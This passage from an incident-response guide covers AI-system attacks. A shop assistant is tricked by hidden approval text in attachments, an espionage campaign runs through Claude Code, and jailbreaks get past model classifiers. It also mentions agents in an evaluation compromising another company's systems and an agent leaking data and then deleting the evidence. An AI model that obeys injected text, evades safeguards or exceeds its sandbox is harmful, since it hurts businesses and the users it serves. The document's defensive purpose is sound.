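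Finally, the analyst escalates the case to someone who can suspend the refund tool, and reports the evidence, the losses so far and whatever is still uncertain. A formal severity score can come later. The shop should set a time limit for the earlier steps, because ten minutes of checking costs it $3,000. If money is still leaving when the time runs out, the analyst should escalate even without a firm answer.

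The shop also needs to recheck alerts it has closed to learn which ones it got wrong. A team's own records can be misleading. In Lee's simulation, the same detector scored 0.993 (where 1 is perfect) against the true labels but 0.313 against the late and error-prone labels that a real team would have. Suppose 1% of closed alerts were closed by mistake. If someone rechecks 50 closed alerts chosen at random each day, the chance of finding at least one mistake is about 39% on the first day and 92% within five days.

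## Slowing the attack to buy time

When an analyst escalates the refund alert, nobody at the shop knows yet how the attack works. Finding and fixing the vulnerability may take hours, but the shop can slow the attack much sooner.

### Protection, detection and reaction

The security author Winn Schwartau proposed measuring security in units of time. Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, set out models built on this idea, and the basic rule is that a system is secure if:

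P > D + R

P is how long the protection delays the attacker, D is how long the defender takes to detect the attack, and R is how long the defender takes to react and stop it. If a burglar needs 30 minutes to cut open a safe and the police arrive 10 minutes after he starts, the contents are secure, even though he could eventually have opened the safe.

Nobody can reliably measure protection time (P) for a computer network, so Schwartau cautiously sets it to zero in a later account. The attacker can then act freely in the system for the detection time plus the reaction time (D + R), which Schwartau calls the exposure time. In his example, a detector notices an intrusion in 10 seconds and takes two minutes to alert the person on duty, who needs five minutes to get to a computer and two minutes to fix the problem. The exposure time is 9 minutes 10 seconds, and all but 10 seconds of it is reaction,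 so a faster detector would hardly help. Detection was the problem in the case of the stolen AI key, which thieves used for roughly three weeks without being noticed.

### What a limit saves

The rule suits a safe, which is either open or shut, better than it suits a thief who takes $50 at a time. For harm that continues at a steady rate, a more useful formula is:

loss = rate of harm × time until it stops

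The refund attack costs the shop $300 a minute. Suppose staff recognise it after 20 minutes and engineers fix the hole 40 minutes later:

$300 × (20 + 40) = $18,000

Now suppose that at minute 20 an automatic limit comes on, allowing one refund every ten minutes. The attacker gets at most four more refunds before the fix:

$300 × 20 + $50 × 4 = $6,200

The limit saves $11,800 and works before anyone understands the attack. It also gives the engineers time to test their repair, because each extra hour costs $300 instead of $18,000. Almost all the remaining loss comes from the first 20 minutes. The total loss would be just over $1,000 if the limit came on after about two and a half minutes, with the alert for more than 25 refunds in five minutes.

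The overall limit would also delay refunds to honest customers. They normally receive about two refunds a minute, so during those 40 minutes about 80 of them would be competing with the attacker for four refunds. The shop should queue their claims rather than refuse them. A limit of one refund per card every ten minutes would still slow this attacker, who sends all the money to one card, and it would affect few honest customers, because few claim twice in ten minutes. The shop might start with the limit on each card and add the overall limit if the attacker switches cards.

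The shop could also create protection time by holding every refund for 90 minutes before paying it. Since detection and repair take an hour in this example, staff could cancel all the false refunds before the shop paid them.

The loss formula works badly when most of the harm comes early. Once an attacker has copied the shop's customer list, slowing the assistant does not reduce the loss, so the shop has to limit the lookup rate beforehand. An attacker could copy 100,000 customer records in 100 minutes at 1,000 lookups a minute, but would need nearly seven days at ten a minute, which gives the shop a reasonable chance of noticing.

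### Ways to contain an attack

The main containment steps differ in what they stop and who else they affect. The times below are rough and assume the team has already built and tested each control.

| Step | Takes effect in | What it stops | How easy it is to undo | Harm to innocent users | Automatic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Seconds | Fast attacks through one account, key or tool | Easy | Delays, mainly for heavy users | Yes |
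| Revoked key | Seconds to minutes | Anyone using that key | Moderate: the owner must install a new key | The owner's product may stop working | Yes, with strong evidence of theft |
| Account ban | Seconds | One account, which the attacker may replace | Easy for the provider, but appeals are slow | Severe for anyone banned by mistake | Short suspensions only |
| Stricter classifier threshold | Minutes | Attacks that score just below the old threshold | Easy | More refusals of honest requests | Within a range set in advance |
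| Weaker fallback model | Minutes | Attacks that need the stronger model's abilities | Easy | Worse answers | Yes, for suspicious accounts |
| Disabled tool | Seconds | All attacks through that tool | Easy, apart from the backlog | Everyone who needs the tool must wait | Yes, for a short time |
| Rollback to an earlier version | Minutes to hours | Attacks on a hole that a recent change opened | Usually easy | Lost features, and old faults return | Rarely |
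| Full shutdown | Minutes | All attacks through the model | Slow to restart safely | Everyone loses the service | No |

Disabling the refund tool is the obvious choice for the refund attack because it stops the losses completely. A stricter classifier threshold would do little to stop the attack, because the fraudulent message scored far below the current threshold.

A weaker model gives less valuable answers to someone distilling it and less capable help to a hacker, but it may be easier to trick into paying a refund. Engineers also can't tell whether rolling back to an earlier version will help until they know when the vulnerability appeared. If the assistant has always obeyed text hidden in attachments, for example, last week's version will do the same.

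Revoking one key may leave an intruder with several others. Underhill (2026), in *AI-Driven Attack Gains AWS Admin Privileges in Under 10 Minutes*, describes attackers who used stolen credentials to gain full control of a company's AWS account, compromised 19 identities and used its Bedrock models. In MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie*, security researcher Marcus Hutchins describes a related mistake, in which staff wipe the infected computer that triggered the alert, unaware that the intruder has already used stolen passwords to move to another. Defenders therefore need to lock every credential the intruder could have read, including those that show no sign of misuse.

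Credentials that expire help contain an attack even if nobody notices the theft. Sysdig, the security company that investigated the AWS case, recommends temporary credentials instead of long-lasting keys. A key that expires after an hour would be useless to a thief who found it the next day. It would have helped less against these intruders, who became administrators in under ten minutes and could then have created their own keys.

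### Which steps can be automatic

An automatic step should be quick to reverse and cheap when the alarm is false. Suspending the refund tool for ten minutes delays about 20 legitimate refunds. If each delay costs the shop $5 in complaints and lost goodwill, a false alarm costs $100, while ten more minutes of the attack would cost $3,000. Suspending the tool is worthwhile if the chance of a real attack is above about 3%, so the shop can automate it even if most of the detector's alarms are false.

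The same calculation rules out an automatic shutdown. Shutting the assistant down for ten minutes would delay nearly 7,000 requests, which at $5 each would cost almost $35,000. Even a confirmed refund attack would not justify that cost, though a leak of customers' addresses might.

Hutchins makes a similar argument for corporate networks. Alerts about programs stealing passwords from a computer's memory are rarely false, so software should immediately disconnect the computer and lock the affected accounts. Staff can reconnect a computer within minutes if the alert was wrong, but they cannot undo a ransomware attack.

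Attackers can also exploit automatic steps. Someone who only wanted to annoy the shop could file enough complaints to keep the refund tool switched off all day. Each automatic step should therefore expire after a set time and alert a person when it begins. If the same step keeps triggering, someone needs to find out why before renewing it.

A person has to take larger steps, and will act faster if the rules already exist. Schwartau had seen companies nearly come to a halt during attacks because they had no agreed procedure. He recommended getting managers to approve in advance a specific response to each kind of alert, so that the administrator could act first and call them afterwards.

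### Stopping the attacker or watching

Containing an attack usually alerts the attacker that someone has noticed, so the defender may prefer to wait and learn which other accounts, victims or methods are involved. Schwartau wrote in Times Higher Education around 2000 that a defender could either block the intruder's address or lure the intruder into a honeypot, a decoy system where the defender can watch and trace them.

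The shop would learn little by waiting. The attacker rotates through 46 accounts, claiming one refund every ten seconds, so all 46 appear in the log within eight minutes. By the time staff recognise the attack at minute 20, each account has claimed at least twice. Watching for another 40 minutes would cost $12,000 and reveal no new accounts.

If the shop still wanted to watch, it could let the assistant go on accepting claims while the payment software held the money. The attacker might then reveal new cards and accounts at no cost to the shop, at least until the attacker checked their balance.

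A provider has a harder choice when the attack harms somebody else. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation by a group that the company believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The operators used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and claimed to be employees of security firms running defensive tests. Their software divided each attack into tasks that looked legitimate in isolation. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as breaking into a network that Claude had mapped.

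Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and investigated it for ten days. The group had targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded. During the investigation, it banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations when it thought this appropriate, and worked with the authorities.

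As a compromise between stopping the attackers and watching them, Anthropic began banning accounts one at a time before it had found them all. Waiting would have left known attackers at work inside other people's networks. But each ban may prompt the operators to move or hide their remaining accounts.

The published report leaves out details needed to judge how well the compromise worked: when Anthropic banned the last account, whether any intrusions began after detection, what the group stole during the ten days, and how soon the victims were warned. In one example from the campaign, Claude took two to six hours to extract a database and sort its contents. An account that stayed active for all ten days would have had time for at least 40 such jobs, one after another. The report does not show that this happened, and Claude slowed the operators by sometimes inventing results, such as passwords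 that did not work.

Banning the accounts may not have ended the intrusions either. Anthropic found evidence that the group had given other teams its access to the breached systems, and those teams could have continued without Claude. A prompt warning would have mattered more than the ban to an organisation in that position.

### How fast a response must be

Much of the recent pressure to automate responses comes from attacks run by AI agents. Elastic's *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS* records an intrusion that made 56 calls to AWS in 141 milliseconds. CyberStrikeAI is an AI tool for penetration testing, in which security staff try to break into systems with the owner's permission. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI After Hackers Use It* (2026) reports that the tool's owner withdrew the free version in November because attackers were using it, but that independent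 copies remain available.

No person could respond within 141 milliseconds, but the intrusion lasted 16 days and involved eight AWS identities and four accounts. If the burst came early, a team that took an hour to lock the identity behind it could still have prevented much of what followed.

The burst is also too fast for a language model to have chosen each call in turn. It averages one call every 2.5 milliseconds. Hutchins puts leading models at 30 to 400 tokens a second, so even the fastest could write only one token between calls. Ordinary code probably made the calls, perhaps a script that an AI agent had started.

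This fits his broader argument that security companies oversell "machine speed" as something new. In 2003, the SQL Slammer worm doubled the number of infected computers every 8.5 seconds. The security company CrowdStrike measures how long criminals take to get from their first foothold to another computer or a more powerful account. The average fell to 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest case took 27 seconds, but the decline began before ChatGPT existed.

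Hutchins also objects to the usual remedy of having AI read the alerts. In many organisations, several departments must discuss an alert before anyone acts, which can take days. If removing the intruder takes 30 minutes, an average attacker wins even when the alert is instantaneous. In Schwartau's terms, companies selling this remedy shorten detection time (D) for customers whose main problem is reaction time (R).

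Hutchins was less convincing when he wrote in September that AI-run attacks were still extremely rare. That month, in Nicole's *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes* (2026), CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers described AI agents carrying out full intrusions in minutes, with 26 such adversaries tracked in 30 days. By 23 November, McCarthy and Ramati's *Agentic Attacks* (2026) reported "explosive growth" in successful AI-run attacks over the previous three weeks. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) describes a "new paradigm of machine-speed intrusions".

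All three companies sell security products, and McCarthy and Ramati work for Wiz, which shares its research internally with Google's team, so those two reports are not independent. The Italian and Swiss cybersecurity agencies, which have less to gain, both issued warnings in late November. The Italian agency had observed agents combining minor weaknesses into complex attacks and writing new code to evade defences as they went. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) reports that the AI search company Perplexity blocked an agent looking for AWS credentials, while related attacks obtained cloud credentials from two other firms. AI-run attacks were therefore no longer extremely rare by the end of 2026, but his point about slow reactions still holds.

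Some steps are very quick whether or not AI is involved. 林 (2026) reports in *AWS誘捕系統實測 AI Agent不到13分鐘狂飆94項入侵指令* that an AI agent took 94 actions on an AWS decoy server in 12.7 minutes, about one every eight seconds. It began testing a planted credential tool within ten seconds. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, hrbrmstr (2026) describes an ordinary script that stole 53 decoy AWS credentials over six days and tried to use each one on Bedrock's cheapest model within ten seconds of stealing it.

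Whole intrusions take longer. Muncaster (2026), in *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target*, reports that AI helped one attacker complete in 72 hours a cloud attack that would otherwise have taken weeks. How fast the defender must be therefore depends on which step they hope to prevent:

| What the defender wants to prevent | Time available in a documented case | What could respond in time |
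|---|---|---|
| First use of a stolen credential | 10 seconds (hrbrmstr) | Software only |
| Full control of a cloud account | Under 10 minutes (Underhill) | Software, or staff on duty who can act alone |
| Spread to a second computer | 29 minutes on average (Hutchins, citing CrowdStrike) | Staff on duty, if removal is quick |
| Completion of a cloud attack | 72 hours (Muncaster) | An investigating team |
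| The rest of a long intrusion | Up to 16 days (Elastic) | An investigating team |

The shop can limit what a stolen key can do, since staff may not revoke it before its first use. A daily spending cap at the provider and a rule that accepts the key only from the shop's own servers both work at any hour. If an alert then locks the key automatically, staff can use the next hour to find out how the thief got it.

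Repairs take even longer. *AI-accelerated attacks demand mitigation now, patching later* (Stevens, 2026) reports advice from AWS and the security company Miggo to contain a newly discovered flaw first and patch it afterwards, because attackers now exploit such flaws within hours. Both companies sell security services, but the refund figures also support containing flaws before patching them.

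## Deciding how serious the attack is and how far to go

Suspending the refund tool stops the shop's losses, but someone still has to decide whether that is enough. If the attacker has also read other customers' orders, the shop may need to take the whole assistant offline and may have to tell a regulator.

### What to know before acting

Before acting, staff need to know roughly whether the harm is continuing, how fast it is growing, which part of the system it passes through and whether anyone can undo it.

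Responders should save the evidence right away, even though this doesn't stop the attack. They should suspend log deletion before anyone rebuilds a server. Identifying the attacker, finding the exact weakness, calculating the total loss and assigning any formal severity score can wait.

A needless shutdown has a fairly predictable cost. As before, ten minutes offline costs the shop almost $35,000, at $5 for each delayed request. The cost of a late shutdown depends on what the attacker does in the meantime. Suppose an alert suggests that someone is copying 1,000 customer records a minute, and that each leaked record will cost the shop $10 in notices, compensation and lost custom. Staff need ten minutes to check. If p is the probability that the alert is right, the expected costs of those ten minutes are:

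assistant left on: p × $100,000

assistant switched off: $35,000

If p is above 35%, the shop should therefore switch the assistant off before checking. A team can act on much weaker evidence if it can disable only the affected part of a system. If the shop can disable order lookups alone, and only a fifth of requests need them, a false alarm costs $7,000 and the threshold falls to 7%.

The $10 is a guess, and so is any probability that a tired analyst estimates late at night. Managers should work through such cases in advance and turn the results into rules that staff can apply without doing the calculations.

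### Settling authority in advance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) updated its guidance on such rules in April 2025. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) replaced a 2012 handbook written when most organisations recovered from an incident within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months. The new guide leaves out detailed procedures because they change too quickly. It has none specific to AI models, but its advice on authority applies to them just as well.

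It recommends a written policy stating which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment. Senior managers may keep the largest decisions, such as closing a critical service, for themselves. This only works if someone can reach them, so the shop needs deputies and a rule for when nobody answers. Its policy might include these entries:

| What staff see | Action | Who may order it | If that person doesn't answer |
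|---|---|---|---|
| More than 25 refunds in five minutes | Suspend the refund tool for ten minutes | Nobody: software does it | Not applicable |
| The same alert, still unexplained after ten minutes | Keep the tool off for up to four hours | Analyst on duty | Second analyst on call |
| The assistant shows one customer another's details | Disable order lookups | Analyst on duty | Any engineer on call |
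| Records are still leaking after that | Take the assistant offline | Head of operations | The deputy after five minutes, then the analyst after five more |

At 1,000 records a minute, each five-minute wait in the last row exposes another 5,000 customers, so the shop might decide that the analyst should not wait.

The policy should also set out when an alert becomes an incident, because declaring one starts the response plan. Nelson and colleagues suggest putting one person in charge of each incident. They advise against handling incidents in order of arrival and list factors for ranking them, including how important the affected system is, what data the attacker reached, how far the attack has progressed and how hard recovery will be. They also distinguish escalation, which brings in more people or time, from elevation, which brings in more senior managers. A team may need only one of these.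 For example, an analyst may need three more engineers to search the logs without needing to involve the chief executive.

Emergency measures ordered by staff need an end date, just as automatic ones do. The NIST guide gives two examples, a workaround that staff must remove within hours and one that may stay for two weeks. It also recommends consulting lawyers before letting an intruder continue in a decoy system, since the intruder may break into something else while the defenders watch.

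A provider may notice an attack before the shop does, because it can compare many customers' traffic. The shop's contract with its provider should therefore state what the provider may do without asking, including whether it may disable the shop's API key on a busy Saturday.

Rehearsals test whether these arrangements work. The shop could trigger a fake refund alert at 3am on a Sunday and time how long staff take to switch off the tool. If they take 25 minutes, a real attack at the usual rate would cost $7,500 in that time. A drill may also show that the deputy has no password for the control panel, or that the switch for refunds turns off order tracking too. Nelson and colleagues recommend including important suppliers in exercises, which for the shop means at least its model provider and payment company.

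### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026, a dispute over one jailbreak took a leading model offline for about 18 days. The developer and the US government had not agreed beforehand on how to judge a jailbreak's severity or what response it would justify.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June alongside Mythos 5, a less restricted version of the same model. Anthropic considers Mythos better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable's safeguards, especially its classifiers, were supposed to keep the most dangerous of those abilities from the public.

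Shortly after the release, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got around the safeguards and published screenshots. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic checked the examples and concluded that some had not come from Fable and that the others contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic also reviewed recent usage and found no evidence that anyone had got past the safeguards to obtain genuinely dangerous material.

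Researchers at Amazon had more success. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they found a way to make the model identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Their findings reached the government. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, adds that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken the model. By its account, the Commerce Department stepped in when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access.

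At 5:21pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an order barring foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own employees, from using either model. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user. CNAS describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict an AI model.

The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the order's most likely legal basis. Under that Act, the Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The department has often done this for chips going to China, but never so broadly. Just Security also notes that the Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, which led some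 people to suspect that the government was singling the company out.

Anthropic obeyed the order but objected to it the same day. The letter gave no specific details of the danger, and the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair legal process. But it argued that recalling models over findings this small would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the same standard applied to everyone.

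The government had reasons to worry. It described the source as a "highly credible trusted partner", and Fable's safeguards were the main barrier between the public and an exceptionally capable hacking tool. A bypass that works on a mild request may lead to one that works on a dangerous request. CNAS notes that the UK's AI Security Institute had developed a Fable jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days, although Anthropic maintained that no tester had found a universal one. Shutting the model down too late could also have allowed irreversible harm, since nobody can withdraw a working exploit once people have copied it.

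Later evidence mostly supports Anthropic on the severity of this jailbreak. On 30 June, Anthropic reported that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Those tests were Anthropic's own, but an outside expert reached a similar view. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, who read the government's copy of the findings unpaid at Anthropic's request. She judged that the prompts worked because they were requests for defensive work. However, Anthropic's first statement did not mention the exploit code, which is the part most likely to alarm an official.

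The government could have asked for the comparison with other models before issuing the order. The comparison took Anthropic hours or days, while the suspension disrupted a product that the company said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) calls the suspension "unprecedented and deeply jarring" for developers and early adopters. The suspension also hurt defenders. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that security staff in allied countries lost access, and that the EU lost Mythos days after Anthropic had offered it.

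On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to selected US organisations. It lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, after the company trained a new classifier to block the reported technique, and access returned on 1 July. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick publicly confirmed the change.

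### What monitoring could and couldn't do

In Anthropic's account, the decisive finding came from outside researchers, not from an alert. This is unsurprising, because a request to find and fix flaws in code looks like routine security work.

A team therefore needs someone to read outside reports as well as alerts. NIST's guide recommends monitoring these reports carefully and taking them seriously. Developers fell short of this, according to Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many leading developers. Developers listened to its findings but disputed their severity, set their own timetables for repairs and did not guarantee that they would act. After the suspension, Anthropic opened a reporting programme for Fable jailbreaks and announced a team to watch its main reporting channels day and night.

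Stored traffic was more useful once somebody had made a claim. Anthropic could check Pliny's screenshots against what Fable had produced and search recent usage for similar cases, which is one purpose of its 30-day retention rule. In the Amazon case, the same search could have shown how many other people had used the technique and what they had obtained. Anthropic did not publish such a count in its statements of 12 and 30 June, though one might have reassured officials more than a general defence of the safeguards.

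The company could not limit the shutdown to the people named in the order because it did not know who they were. Checking every user's nationality beforehand would have been intrusive, and few companies would have predicted this order. But a provider can prepare for more likely cases by recording which accounts belong to verified organisations, so it can keep hospitals or security teams connected while it suspends everyone else. CNAS lists limiting access to verified users as a step between repairing a jailbreak and withdrawing the model.

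### Anthropic's severity scale

After the dispute, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with hacking. It had been working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS, scores a technique on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | What earns a low score | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools or models can do the same | The output greatly speeds up even experts |
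| Breadth | How many hacking tasks it works on | It works on one vulnerability | It works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work it takes to turn the technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | A trusted researcher has kept it secret | It is already public |

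The sum of the four scores determines the level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the technique is CJS-0, however easy it is to find and use.

One of Anthropic's examples concerns Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in December 2021 in widely used logging software. If someone jailbroke a model today and got it to find this flaw, Anthropic would rate the jailbreak CJS-0, because every vulnerability scanner already detects the flaw and the capability gain is zero. The same jailbreak in December 2021 would have received a higher rating, because Anthropic assumes that no other tool could find the flaw then. At the other end of the scale, Anthropic gives a CJS-4 rating to a public prompt, mentioned in *Anthropic widens Fable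 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026), that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many hacking tasks.

Reviewers may raise the calculated level but never lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak produced one exceptionally dangerous result, if nobody can fix the weakness soon, or if combining the jailbreak with another known one makes it worse. The rule prevents a company from playing down a bad result after the calculation, but it does less to stop the company from scoring an axis too low. A low score matters most on the capability axis, because a zero there overrides the other three.

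Based on Anthropic's own tests, the Amazon technique would probably score zero on capability gain and be rated CJS-0. The scale therefore incorporates the argument Anthropic made against the government. It's a good argument, but it means governments will want someone other than the developer to run the comparison. CNAS proposes giving this job to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the US Commerce Department, and the National Security Agency. They would reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on models across the industry. CNAS also suggests rating whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange or throughout a long agent task, which Anthropic's axes do not measure separately.

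Logs can supply part of the score by showing which tasks the technique worked on, how many attempts the attacker needed and whether unrelated accounts were using it. They can't show what other tools can do, so someone has to test those.

*New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed its own rating system in November. The system resembles CVSS, which is commonly used to score software vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* warns against relying too heavily on such scores. The CVSS base score doesn't account for whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or what the affected machine does. The US cyber agency CISA has stopped using it to set federal repair deadlines. Jailbreak scores have the same problem because the harm depends on what the model is connected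 to.

The shop's refund attack costs $432,000 a day, but it would not register on Anthropic's scale because it gives a hacker no new ability. For an agent with tools, the shop would do better to grade the agent's actions. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) proposes a scale from L0 to L6, which ordinary software calculates from the agent's action log. An agent that ignores a malicious instruction scores L0. An agent that sends private content to an outside address and then deletes the sent message scores L6, because the deletion makes the leak worse. In tests, one defence appeared to stop every attack even though the agent had still taken an action outside its proper scope. Leading AI models mostly gave the same grades as the software but tended to miss sequences in which one action makes another worse, so the shop should not leave the grading to a model alone.

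### When the law requires a report

Regulators set deadlines for reporting some incidents, but the laws written for AI developers cover only very serious ones. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires companies that train the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The term covers theft or alteration of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and loss of control of a model, if either causes death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury,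 the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The amended act's definition of such an incident largely follows California's.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days. The Act sets separate deadlines of up to 15 days for providers of high-risk systems, such as recruitment tools. The shop is more likely to have to report under Europe's General Data Protection Regulation. If it has European customers and an attacker reads their data, it must normally notify the data-protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at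 risk.

| Event | Rule | Deadline | What the logs must supply by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury from a critical safety incident | California SB 53 | 24 hours | The account involved, what the model provided, who is in danger and whether the activity continues |
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | EU code of practice | 2 days | Times and outputs that link the model to the disruption |
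| Breach of personal data | General Data Protection Regulation | 72 hours | What kinds of data leaked, and roughly how many people and records |
| Critical safety incident | New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | When it happened and the facts that make it reportable |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | EU code of practice | 5 days | Who reached the weights, by what route and how much data left |
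| Death of a person | EU code of practice | 10 days | The relevant conversations and a timeline |
| Critical safety incident without imminent danger | California SB 53 | 15 days | The date, a plain account, the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | EU code of practice | 15 days | What the model did and how it contributed to the harm |

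The rules differ on which incidents must be reported. Stealing a model's weights would trigger the EU code's five-day deadline, but in California the theft would count as a critical safety incident only if somebody was hurt. The Fable jailbreak would probably not have required a report under any of these rules, because nobody has shown that it caused harm. Developers and governments therefore depend on voluntary arrangements for many of the warnings that come before an incident. Anthropic, for example, has promised to notify the US government quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.

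Under most of these rules, the time limit runs from when the company learns of the incident, which may be long after the attack. If the shop found out at 10:02 on Saturday 14 November that the attacker had read other customers' addresses, it would have until 10:02 on Tuesday to report, and more than half of that time would fall on the weekend. The data-protection rules let a company supply details in stages, so the shop could first report that the attacker reached up to 5,000 records and correct the number later.

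A log of the assistant's order lookups would let staff count in minutes how many orders the attacker saw. Without it, they might have to assume that the attacker saw every order in the database and notify far more customers than necessary. Drills should therefore include running a real query against the logs and writing the first report with a lawyer on call.

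## Finding and closing the exploited hole

While the refund tool is suspended, honest customers have to wait for their money. Before the shop can safely switch the tool back on, its engineers have to learn how the attack works and make sure it no longer does. They can follow seven steps, which often overlap in practice:

1. Reconstruct the attack from the logs.
2. Reproduce it in a copy of the system where it can do no harm.
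3. Decide whether the fault lies in the model, a classifier, a permission or ordinary software.
4. Search past traffic for the same method.
5. Repair the fault.
6. Test that the repair stops the attack without obstructing honest users.
7. Watch for the attack's return.

### From the log to the cause

The engineers start with one false refund and use its request identifier to find the attachment, which contains the hidden text saying that the shop has already approved the refund. They also look at what the same accounts sent earlier, because an attacker's failed attempts often show which part of the method matters. If three attachments with only a request for money failed and a fourth with a claim of prior approval succeeded, that claim is probably the cause.

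Reproducing the attack requires a copy of the assistant with the same model version, standing instructions and documents. The copy should have invented customers, a fake payment service that only records commands, and no internet connection. Without this isolation, test systems can do real damage. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to tighten isolation and network controls after agents running a hacking evaluation compromised another company's systems.

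Since a model may respond differently each time, the engineers should run every test many times and change one thing at a time. Suppose they replay a repeat claim on an order that the shop has already refunded, and get these results:

| What the engineers change | False refunds in 100 runs | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98 | The copy reproduces the attack |
| Delete the hidden text | 0 | The assistant refuses repeat claims unless the text misleads it |
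| Tell the model to ignore approvals in attachments | 31 | Better instructions help but are unreliable |
| Use a newer model | 12 | A better model also leaves a gap |
| Send the refund command directly, without the model | 100 | The payment software pays any claim marked as approved |

The attacker fooled the model and got past the classifier, but the last row shows that the payment software never independently checked the approval. That is an ordinary software fault, and the shop can repair it without waiting for its provider. If the attacker had only wanted forbidden text, the model or a classifier would have needed the fix instead. If the assistant had revealed other customers' orders, the fault would have been a permission that let it look them up.

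Some attacks depend on several faults at once. OpenAI describes one in which the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) combined traditional software vulnerabilities with a technique for hijacking an AI agent. It worked about half the time, so an engineer who saw one replay fail could easily have dismissed it. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. SecurityWeek reports another quick repair in June 2026, after the security company Zenity found a way to plant an invisible agent that took instructions from an attacker by email. OpenAI accepted the report within a day and fixed the flaw within three. In both cases, outside researchers had already worked out the attack, so a team that starts with only a log will probably take longer.

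Once the engineers know the cause, they can search for the attack's effect as well as its wording. The shop's records show which refunds its staff approved, so a search for refunds that the assistant marked as approved without a matching staff record would find the attack even if every attachment were different. This search would also cover a longer period than a search of the messages, because it needs only the metadata. The engineers should search before they finish the repair, in case the attacker has also used a version that the repair would miss.

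### Learning from one example

When engineers have to close the hole with a better classifier, they may have only a few examples to train it on. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a few examples could be enough. People had publicly broken several supposedly robust defences within hours of their release, so the paper proposed watching for new jailbreaks and quickly blocking the whole class each one belonged to.

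The team's main technique was to generate variants of an observed jailbreak. A language model summarised the jailbreak's strategy, then wrote similar prompts aimed at other harmful requests, with 1,000 attempts for each strategy. The team used the results in five defences:

| Defence | How it uses the examples | How it performed |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned guard | Retrains a classifier that reads each prompt | Best on both familiar attacks and new variants |
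| Text patterns | A language model writes and refines search patterns | Strong on familiar attacks, much weaker on variants |
| Embeddings | Trains a simple classifier on numerical summaries of prompts | Also much weaker on variants |
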